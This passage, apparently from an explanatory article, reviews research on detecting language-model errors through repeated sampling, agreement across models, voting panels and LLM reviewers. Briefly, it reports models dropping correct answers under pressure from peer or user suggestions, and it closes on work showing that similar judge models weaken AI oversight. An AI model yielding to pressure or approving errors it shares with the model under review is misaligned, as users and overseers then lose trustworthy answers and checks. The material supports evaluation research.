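Ding's comparison of confidence signals on 50 questions was a side experiment in a much larger audit of self-consistency. In the main study, 53 people on a graduate computer science course each asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family a set of questions, 50 times per question at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. The participants produced 5,300 entries, or 265,000 answers in total. Each entry contains the 50 answers one person collected to one question from one model with one style of prompt.

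Agreement was related to being right in every comparison, but never strongly. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, and they were higher on AIME, where there are many more ways to be wrong. These are the results on GPQA Diamond:

| | Most common answer right | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
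| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

*The participants did not all use the same questions, so small differences between rows mean little.*

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, reached 80% agreement on 77% of its entries, and 48% of those were wrong. Accepting only the entries that reached 80% agreement kept about 83% of the right answers, but also 71% of the wrong ones. This raised the chance that an answer was right from 48% to only 52%, which multiplied the odds by about 1.2. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the multiplier was about 1.9. The rule did worst on the model that agreed with itself most, because most of that model's wrong answers passed too.

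On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though they had written their own prompts, so the errors were not just due to chance in sampling. A few of these questions may have a faulty answer key.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, is several generations old, and answers without a separate reasoning stage. The participants did not record the exact versions they used. Ding reran 48 of the questions on the April 2025 version and again found that GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent across repeats than the mini model's, but no more accurate.

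### Rewording and redrawing

When a model repeats its answer to a multiple-choice question, part of the agreement comes from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and that of GPT-4.1 from 46% to 39%. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions, but GPT-4.1 mini kept the same answer through every shuffle on only 35% of the questions, and both models avoided option D whatever it contained. Someone who repeated the questions without shuffling the options would have mistaken some of this position bias for confidence.

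Khanbayov and Kurban compared repetition with variation more directly, using charts. A program can draw the same data in many styles, so any change in the answer must come from the model. They compared eight answers about one fixed image with one answer about each of eight redrawn versions. For the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single answer and a vote over eight answers about the same image were each right 64.4% of the time, while a vote over the redrawn charts was right 70.1% of the time. Redrawing helped the other two models by similar amounts. Agreement across redrawn charts was also a better guide to which answers were right than agreement across repeated answers. Changing the plotting software had by far the largest effect, and most other changes, such as the colours, had no detectable effect. This suggests that a few substantial changes to a question help more than many cosmetic ones.

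Rewording a question can't expose every error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "semantic illusion" for a question that a model gets wrong as first worded but right in at least one rewording, and "confabulation" for one that it gets wrong in every version. (Farquhar and co-authors used "confabulation" for almost the opposite, the unstable errors that semantic entropy is meant to catch.) Rewording can reveal a semantic illusion, although the user still has to find out which of the conflicting answers is right. If the model gives the same wrong answer to every version, rewording can't reveal the error, because a correct answer would be just as consistent.

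### Results on newer models

Ding also ran a small check on three Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of such answers were wrong. Again the most consistent model was not the most accurate, but the percentages are rough because the check used only 48 questions.

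The best evidence on newer models comes from finance. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from professional exams and on calculations from financial tables. Each test consisted of an original question and three variants, which might be rewordings, translations, versions with the options reordered or versions with irrelevant text added. Zhang and colleagues scored consistency from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as high. Scaled down from 23,170 tests to 1,000, the results were:

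| | High consistency | Low consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 845 | 68 | 913 |
| Wrong answers | 52 | 35 | 87 |
| Total | 897 | 103 | 1,000 |

About a third of the low-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the high-consistency ones, so the odds of error were about eight times as high. But high-consistency answers still accounted for 60% of all errors. Accepting only those answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. A stricter threshold would still let through most of the remaining errors, because in 78% of them the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

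The share of errors that were consistent also varied by task, from 48% on the first-level exam for financial analysts to 83% on the table calculations. Errors on the calculations were mostly consistent even though a calculation has far more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, perhaps because a model that misreads a table tends to misread it the same way each time.

High-consistency answers were much more reliable here than in Ding's audit, largely because these models got 91% of the questions right overall. The consistency rule multiplied the odds of an answer being right by only about 1.5.

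Many newer models reason at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off, using eight answers per question on five maths and science tests. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On GPQA Diamond, the chance of a match for the smaller model rose from 65% to 77%. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. These two effects offset each other, so voting helped about as much with reasoning on as with it off. Giving more weight to more confident answers did not significantly beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test.

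### Why some errors repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if fifteen further samples all have the same meaning as the first. In its tests of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this pattern holds as models improve, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

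Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low range follows almost directly from the definition of entropy, because fifteen identical answers have an entropy of 0 and no right answer can score lower. Other signals also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. For Llama 3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for token probabilities and from 0.92 to 0.79 for a probe trained on the model's internal activity.

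Post-training may be one reason models repeat the same wrong answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used more than 22,000 factual questions to compare five small open models before and after post-training. Wrong answers that the models gave with a probability of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions the models had got wrong this way, 68% of the errors came back identically. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 after it, which is no better than chance.

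That last figure is not typical of every post-trained model. Althoubi measured entropy over eight answers in post-trained models and got AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.88. The questions may explain much of the difference, since Huang and colleagues asked for facts, many of them obscure, while Althoubi mostly used problems that a model can work out.

A model may also repeat a wrong answer because it is more likely to give that answer than other wrong ones. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's released data to test how much of the agreement on wrong answers this explains. For each question, they used all the runs except one to estimate how likely the model was to give each wrong answer. They then simulated independent draws from those probabilities and compared the result with the run they had left out. In the GPT-4.1 family,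 the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majority answers on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME. In five newer open-weight models, it reproduced practically all of it.

The rest of the agreement in the GPT-4.1 data could come from preferences that shifted between runs, perhaps because each participant wrote a different prompt. The open-weight models all received the same prompts, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the models or the methods caused the difference. Either way, a fixed preference accounts for most of the wrong agreement, and asking more times only measures that preference more precisely. The study doesn't show where the preferences come from.

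### Where repetition helps

Repeating a question is most useful for finding unstable answers. In the finance tests, low-consistency answers made up about a tenth of the total but contained 40% of the errors. Someone who can check only 100 answers out of 1,000 would find about four times as many errors by checking the low-consistency ones as by picking at random.

Asking several times also shows which questions deserve more effort. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers clearly agree. It needed about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with no increase in errors. This can save a lot of computation in software that answers thousands of questions a day. A person can ask three times, stop if the answers match and an error would do little harm, and otherwise ask again or look the answer up.

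Replacing an unstable answer with another attempt by the same model may not help. Sethi calculates the net effect as the wrong answers that become right minus the right answers that become wrong. Of the 103 low-consistency answers in the finance table, 68 were right. If a new attempt corrected 40% of the 35 wrong answers and spoiled 25% of the right ones, it would fix 14 and break 17. In one of Sethi's own tests on a small model, agreement across reworded prompts separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. But acting on that agreement took more than four times as many model calls as answering once and changed no outcomes.

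## Asking different models

Asking one model the same question repeatedly mostly shows which answer that model tends to give. Another model may tend to give a different answer, so asking it too can expose an error that the first model makes every time. The usual measure is cross-model agreement, the share of models that give the same answer. This measure is useful only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and even models from different companies share many mistakes.

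### How to compare models

The simplest way to get different mistakes is to use models from different developers. For *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues needed a group of models whose answers were plausible but varied. According to MIT News, they tried many approaches that were more complex, but choosing models from different companies worked best.

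Varying the method also makes sense. For a calculation, one model can reason in words while another writes and runs a program. For a factual question, one can answer from memory while another searches the web. If both search and find the same page, they may both repeat its mistakes. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), 34 models answered 169 radiology questions with and without retrieved material. Agreement was higher with the material on 106 questions, but the majority was wrong on 11 of those.

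Each model should get the original question in a new conversation, with no mention of any other model's answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then told them that several other models agreed on a different answer. When that answer was wrong, the models gave up their correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions where they had to recall a fact in their own words. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that this kind of pressure misleads models that start out right much more easily than it corrects models that start out wrong. Larger models resist it better. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion parameters went along with a unanimous wrong group about 7% of the time, compared with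 28% for models with 4 billion or fewer. One pasted answer may have less influence than a whole group, but leaving it out takes no extra effort.

The next step is to compare the models' reasons as well as their conclusions. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical questions. On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their explanations shared only about one in eleven of the clinical concepts that either model cited. Different reasons can make a shared answer more credible if they are independent. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) describes a problem on which several models reached the same answer by two independent calculations. But if the reasons contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if the conclusions match.

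Models can also give matching reasons because they share a misconception. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes a test for medical questions on which the vote is unanimous, which involves finding the strongest evidence against the answer, showing it to the models and counting how many keep their answer. The idea is that a model that knows the subject can explain why the objection fails. But models also abandon right answers under pressure, so a changed answer is a reason to look the point up rather than proof of an error.

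When models give different answers, it is most useful to find the exact claim on which they differ. Suppose two chatbots both answer that a tenant may end a lease early, but one gives the notice period as one month and the other as two. The user now knows to check the notice period in the lease, which is better evidence than a tie-breaking answer from a third chatbot.

### What agreement between two models is worth

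Suppose a user asks models A and B the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each model gets 80% right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If wrong answers are also spread evenly over the three wrong options, the models choose the same wrong option on a third of that 4%.

Suppose instead that each model is still right 80% of the time, but both are wrong on 12% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those.

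| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Only one right | 320 | 160 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 72 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 48 |
| Models agree | 653 | 792 |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98% | 91% |

Agreement from model B multiplies the odds that model A is right by 12 if their errors are independent, but by only 2.5 if their errors are shared. The user can't tell these cases apart without an answer key. Models with shared errors also agree more often, so they may look more trustworthy.

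Disagreement is informative in both cases. With shared errors, model A is right on only 80 of the 208 questions where the models disagree, so a disagreement lowers the chance that A is right from 80% to 38%.

The share of questions on which both models are wrong depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation r between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula

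both wrong = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

An r of 0 means the errors are independent. In the example, both error rates are 0.2 and r is 0.5, so the chance that both models are wrong is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. Lowering r to 0.4 would reduce that chance only to 10.4%. Using two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, with r still at 0.5, would reduce it to 5.5%, so accuracy can matter more than diversity.

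Gorbett and colleagues used probes on the internal activity of 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that the probes for both models judged true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. A user who swaps a strong second model for a weaker one just to get a different brand may gain nothing.

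### How often models make the same mistake

The 60% in the example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 350 models. In one of its datasets, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

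Asking a model from a different company does not guarantee an independent second opinion. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, but on Helm this added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. In the study's regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match about 13 points more often when both are wrong.

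But random choice is a weak baseline. Exam writers design wrong options to be tempting, so the wrong answers of two people working independently would also match more than a third of the time. In addition, some shared "errors" are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in the MMLU-Pro test that all 37 models got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

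Newer models still share errors. In a small exploratory check of the GPT-4.1 and Claude families, Ding found that the two smaller tiers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average error correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 among 15 models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The example's value of 0.5 is therefore slightly pessimistic for an average pair, but some pairs' errors are more strongly correlated than that.

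### Panels and effective votes

Under the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as a jury grows, provided that each juror is right more often than not and the jurors' errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how far this holds for a panel of nine AI models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

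The panel read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli scored the verdicts on 1,000 pairs against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges who would carry the same information:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

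The formula, which comes from survey sampling, gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of n correlated votes. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r, about 2.6 here. A tenth judge with the same correlation would raise it only from 2.18 to 2.21.

If the errors had been independent, the majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Keeping only the best judge from each family didn't help either. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

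Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. But 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, whereas only about 0.02% would have been if the judges had been independent.

These sentence pairs are an unusually hard test, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree. A model with a stricter idea of "contradiction" than the annotators may be marked wrong without misreading anything, and several models trained on similar material may share that idea. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the models' shared errors.

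Larger panels run into the same limit. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on the same kinds of task and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. It also found that the most accurate judges do not always make the most accurate panel. Replacing up to two of the top five or seven judges with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

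A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops. This panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, but it beat every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

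### When every model is wrong

A vote can't choose the right answer if no model has given it. Chen calls the share of questions on which every model is wrong the co-failure rate, and points out that it limits more than voting. A router, which is a program that picks one model for each question, has the same limit. So does any other system whose final answer must come from one of the models:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − co-failure rate

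Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Of the 330 questions that every model attempted, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. With so few such questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best model was right 83.6% of the time, so combining models could raise accuracy by at most 11.2 points, to 94.8%.

Pairwise correlations don't determine this limit. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of them. It may be that all three fail on a quarter of the questions and exactly one fails on each of the others, or that none fails on a quarter of the questions and exactly two fail on each of the others. The correlation between any two models is 0 in both cases, but the co-failure rate is 25% in the first and 0% in the second. Measuring that rate means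 counting the questions that every model gets wrong, which requires an answer key.

The format of the questions also matters. Chen gave models the same 79 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with and without the answer options. The share of questions that every model got wrong, called the co-failure rate, was zero with the options and 12.7% (10 questions) without them. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually guess the right answer. A co-failure rate near zero on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that any model knew the answers.

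The limit is hard to reach in practice. Chen trained or prompted four routers to pick the best of 15 models for each question, and none clearly beat always using the single best model overall. When GPT-5-mini acted as the router, it chose the same top model for every question.

### When a vote loses to its best member

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, without web access. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

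Differences in the models' ability probably explain much of the result. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and every model had one vote, so the weaker models could outvote the stronger ones. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and was about 10 points above their average. It would have been a good choice for someone with no idea which model to trust, but anyone who knew that Gemini was the best would have done better using Gemini alone.

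At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4% is therefore not evidence of hidden knowledge that a better voting rule could recover, though Manrique and colleagues take it to mean that the group "knows" the answer.

Some of the questions nearly every model missed depended on a document the models had not seen, or on a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. In such cases the models all lack the same information, so asking more models can't help, though giving them the document might.

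Chen also found that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone when the models differ in accuracy. Across all 455 ways of choosing three models from a group of 15, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three on a hard test, and 2 points less accurate on an easier one. With six models of similar accuracy, combining answers from different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than using repeated answers from the single best model.

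### Errors that other models expose

Hamidieh and colleagues designed their method specifically for errors that a model repeats. They sampled several answers from the model under test and from models of similar size, then used software to score how close the answers were in meaning, from 0 to 1. The method calculates

- self-uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the whole group's
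- cross-model uncertainty = total uncertainty − self-uncertainty

Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to the group's answers. Its self-uncertainty is 0.05, so it looks reliable when asked the same question repeatedly, but its total uncertainty of 0.60 is a sign that its answers may be wrong.

The main tests used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. On every task, two answers from each of the five models gave a better warning of errors, on average, than ten answers from one model. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on questions that require combining facts from several documents, and by 0.13 on translation from German. Among the 5% of answers that the models repeated most consistently, wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model uncertainty than right ones, so the method caught some confident errors.

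The gains were smaller on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, where different models may well have picked up the same false belief. They were also modest for the larger commercial models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Disagreement worked best when a question had one correct answer that models would word similarly. But two good summaries of an article can differ a lot without either being wrong.

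*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the strongest case for consensus. Liu generated 12 solutions to each problem with the model Qwen3-235B and compared ways of choosing among them. One way was to take the most common answer, and another was to use networks trained to rate solutions. Liu's own method had models from different companies solve the problem separately, then chose the answer that most of them gave.

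| Right answers chosen | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of Qwen's 12 answers | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Best of four trained scoring models | 95.6% | 56.7% | 32.3% |
| Cross-model consensus | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |

Consensus clearly beat most of the scoring models. Its lead over the best of them was within the margin of error on MATH-500 and GPQA, and the two tied on the 30 AIME problems. Consensus also needs no training data, which helps in subjects where nobody has built a good scoring model.

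Liu also tested asking two models first and bringing in two more only if they disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the accuracy of the full four-model panel with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of 4.

Liu's results also suggest that Chen's 5.2% may be too high. On the full MATH-500, Qwen got at least one of its 12 solutions right on 98.6% of the problems, so it failed every time on only about 7 of the 500. Chen found 17 problems out of 330 that 67 models all missed. On some of those 17, the automatic marking may have failed to recognise correct answers, which Chen acknowledges can happen. Time or length limits could also have cut some solutions short.

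### Why the results differ

Kohli and Liu reach almost opposite verdicts on panels, but both found that unanimous answers were much more likely to be right than the panel's answers in general. Putting their results in the same form makes the difference look smaller:

| | Questions with unanimous answers | Panel right overall | Panel right when unanimous | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
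| MATH-500 (Liu, four models) | 85% | 96% | 99.5% | about 9 |
| GPQA Diamond (Liu, four models) | 13% | 37% | 77% | about 6 |
| Sentence pairs (Kohli, nine models) | 32% | 72% | 91% | about 4 |
| MMLU-Pro (Liu, four models) | 48% | 46% | 70% | about 3 |

*The multipliers and two of the unanimity rates are calculations from the published figures.*

All four multipliers are higher than the 1.2 to 1.9 for high self-consistency in the GPT-4.1 and finance tests, although the models and questions were different. The GPQA row is the least certain because only about 26 answers were unanimous and the panel's overall accuracy was 37%, far below the 85% Chen measured for the best model on that test. Something in Liu's set-up may have lowered the models' accuracy.

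One reason for the spread is that wrong answers vary more when a question has no fixed options, as they do with repeated samples. All four of Liu's models gave the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions (some of which may have faulty answer keys). Agreement can therefore be a good guide on open-ended questions even when the co-failure rate is high. If every model gives a different wrong answer, a vote can't find the right one, but the user can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong.

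Questions of judgement are harder to check this way, because models may interpret the material in the same way. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models read maths tutoring conversations and diagnosed what each student had got wrong. On scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.77 with each other, but their consensus scored only 0.57 with the experts' final labels. The best single model scored 0.60. The human raters had disagreed before settling on those labels, so the gap is partly a difference of interpretation. Still, a user who saw only the models' agreement would have overestimated how well they matched the experts.

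How well a panel of models appears to perform also depends on what it is compared with. Liu mainly compared consensus with repeated answers from one model and with scoring models, while Kohli, Manrique and Chen compared votes with the best single model. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat the best member when the models are very unequal. But identifying the best member usually requires an answer key, and the best model on one subject may not be the best on another. A user who already knows which model is strongest can take its answer and treat disagreement from the others only as a warning, so that weaker models can't outvote it.

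When a panel is closely split, evidence from outside the models can help more than another vote. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced one vote in panels judging computer code with the result of running the code's tests. The panels' effective number of votes barely changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 points on decisions with a margin of one vote. Replacing one vote can't overturn a larger majority, so this method can't correct unanimous errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) aims to catch those by estimating when a panel's approval is likely to reflect a shared error and sending such approvals to be checked against sources.

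## Having a model review the answer

A user can also ask a model to find errors in an answer. Researchers call this model an LLM judge or a reviewer model. A reviewer can identify the step that fails, which a vote can't do. But reviewers accept many wrong answers and object to some right ones. Their error rates depend as much on the set-up and on which model wrote the answer as on the reviewer.

### Setting up a review

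The model that wrote the answer is the most convenient reviewer, but models often overlook mistakes in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot and found it in most of the models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4. The models seem able to find these mistakes but don't use that ability. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89% across fourteen open models. A user with only one model is therefore better off pasting the answer into a new conversation and presenting it as someone else's work.

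It also matters whether the reviewer sees the answer before solving the problem. Models tend to move towards an answer even when a user only mentions it. In *Check My Work?* (2025), this changed the model's answer on as many as 10% to 20% of questions. Having the reviewer solve the problem first avoids this, but a mistake in its own solution can then make it reject a right answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found such a mistake in 39% of the cases where a reviewer rejected a right answer to a hard problem. If the two solutions differ, the next step is to find the first line where they disagree.

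A reference answer makes reviewing much easier. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model was given the official answers to legal questions and used them to mark GPT-4o's answers. Taking human ratings as the standard, it passed about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they weren't specific enough. A pass from this judge multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 26. Written criteria can also help. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a test on the EU's AI Act, a person checked a sample of 50 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them.

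Without a reference, the user can ask the model for one overall verdict or ask it to look for errors step by step. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 accepted invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones when it reviewed each proof as a whole. Reviewing sentence by sentence also failed. An agent that checked each deduction and then had to confirm any suspected flaw found the fatal error in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. It makes sense to ask for the first error, because everything that depends on it is also in doubt. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step reviewing, counts any step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong.

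If the reviewer has to choose between two answers, the user should ask twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. One of the stronger judge models in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was swapped. The user can also let the reviewer run programs or look things up. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes such reviewers, which reach a verdict through explicit checks, from those that only read what the user supplies.

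### A worked review

An invented example shows how the wording of the request can change the result. Suppose a model has to prove that n² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every odd number n above 1, and it writes:

1. n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1).
2. Both factors are even, and one of any two consecutive even numbers is divisible by 4, so the product is divisible by 8.
3. One of the three consecutive numbers n − 1, n and n + 1 is divisible by 3, so the product is divisible by 3.
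4. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, the product is divisible by 24.

If the user asks "Does this proof look correct?", the reviewer may just repeat the argument and say yes, because the product is divisible by both 8 and 3. If the user instead asks for the first step that doesn't follow, with a number for which it fails, the reviewer has to try some numbers. Step 3 fails at n = 9, because the multiple of 3 among 8, 9 and 10 is 9, which is not one of the two factors. The product is 8 × 10 = 80, which isn't divisible by 24. The user can confirm this in seconds without trusting the reviewer.

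A current model would probably catch an error this simple under either request, but reviewers fail in the same way on harder proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which the open model GPT-OSS-120B repeated an invalid step and approved it. In another review, the model made up a missing justification and then passed the proof. The equivalent in the example would be silently assuming that n is not a multiple of 3. One of the paper's prompts makes use of this tendency by telling the reviewer to repair the proof, and to mark it wrong if the repair is more than trivial.

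No single prompt caught every error. An automated search produced 12 prompts, and with at least one of them, GPT-OSS-120B found the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest prompt alone, it found the error in 108. These figures are optimistic because the search used the same 140 proofs. The prompts also led the model to reject up to 37% of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues got a usable reviewer by combining 12 reviews and accepting a proof only if at least 8 passed it.

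### The reviewer's ability and the author's

Models that are better at solving problems are generally better at reviewing solutions, but the relationship weakens on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models review one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. On hard mathematics problems, reviewing accuracy levelled off at around 65% (chance is 50%), however good the reviewer was at solving problems.

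Wrong answers were much harder to catch when a stronger model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it had passed every right answer, a pass would have multiplied the odds that the answer was right by about 3 for the weaker model and only 1.2 for the stronger one. Weak models often contradict themselves or make calculation errors, while strong models more often miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution reads well. These models are old, but the result suggests that a reviewer's error rates may not hold when a stronger model starts writing the answers.

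Newer model reviewers still pass many flawed proofs. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model reviewers with 48 expert evaluators on university-level proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

| Judge | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs rejected | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38% | 9% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 12% | 2.2 |
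| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 2% | 1.3 |

*The multipliers and two of the rejection rates are calculations from the published figures.*

When GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, passes a proof, the chance that the proof is sound rises from 68% to 83%. Giving it a stricter marking scheme hardly changed how well its scores matched the experts'.

A model that writes proofs well may still judge them poorly. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs but missed many when reviewing other proofs. It accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, the latter nearly always because it was too strict. The much smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

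### Preference for similar answers

A reviewer that relies on its own knowledge will tend to approve an answer that contains its own mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with nine judges and 39 models on more than 8,000 questions. They first measured how similar two models are:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

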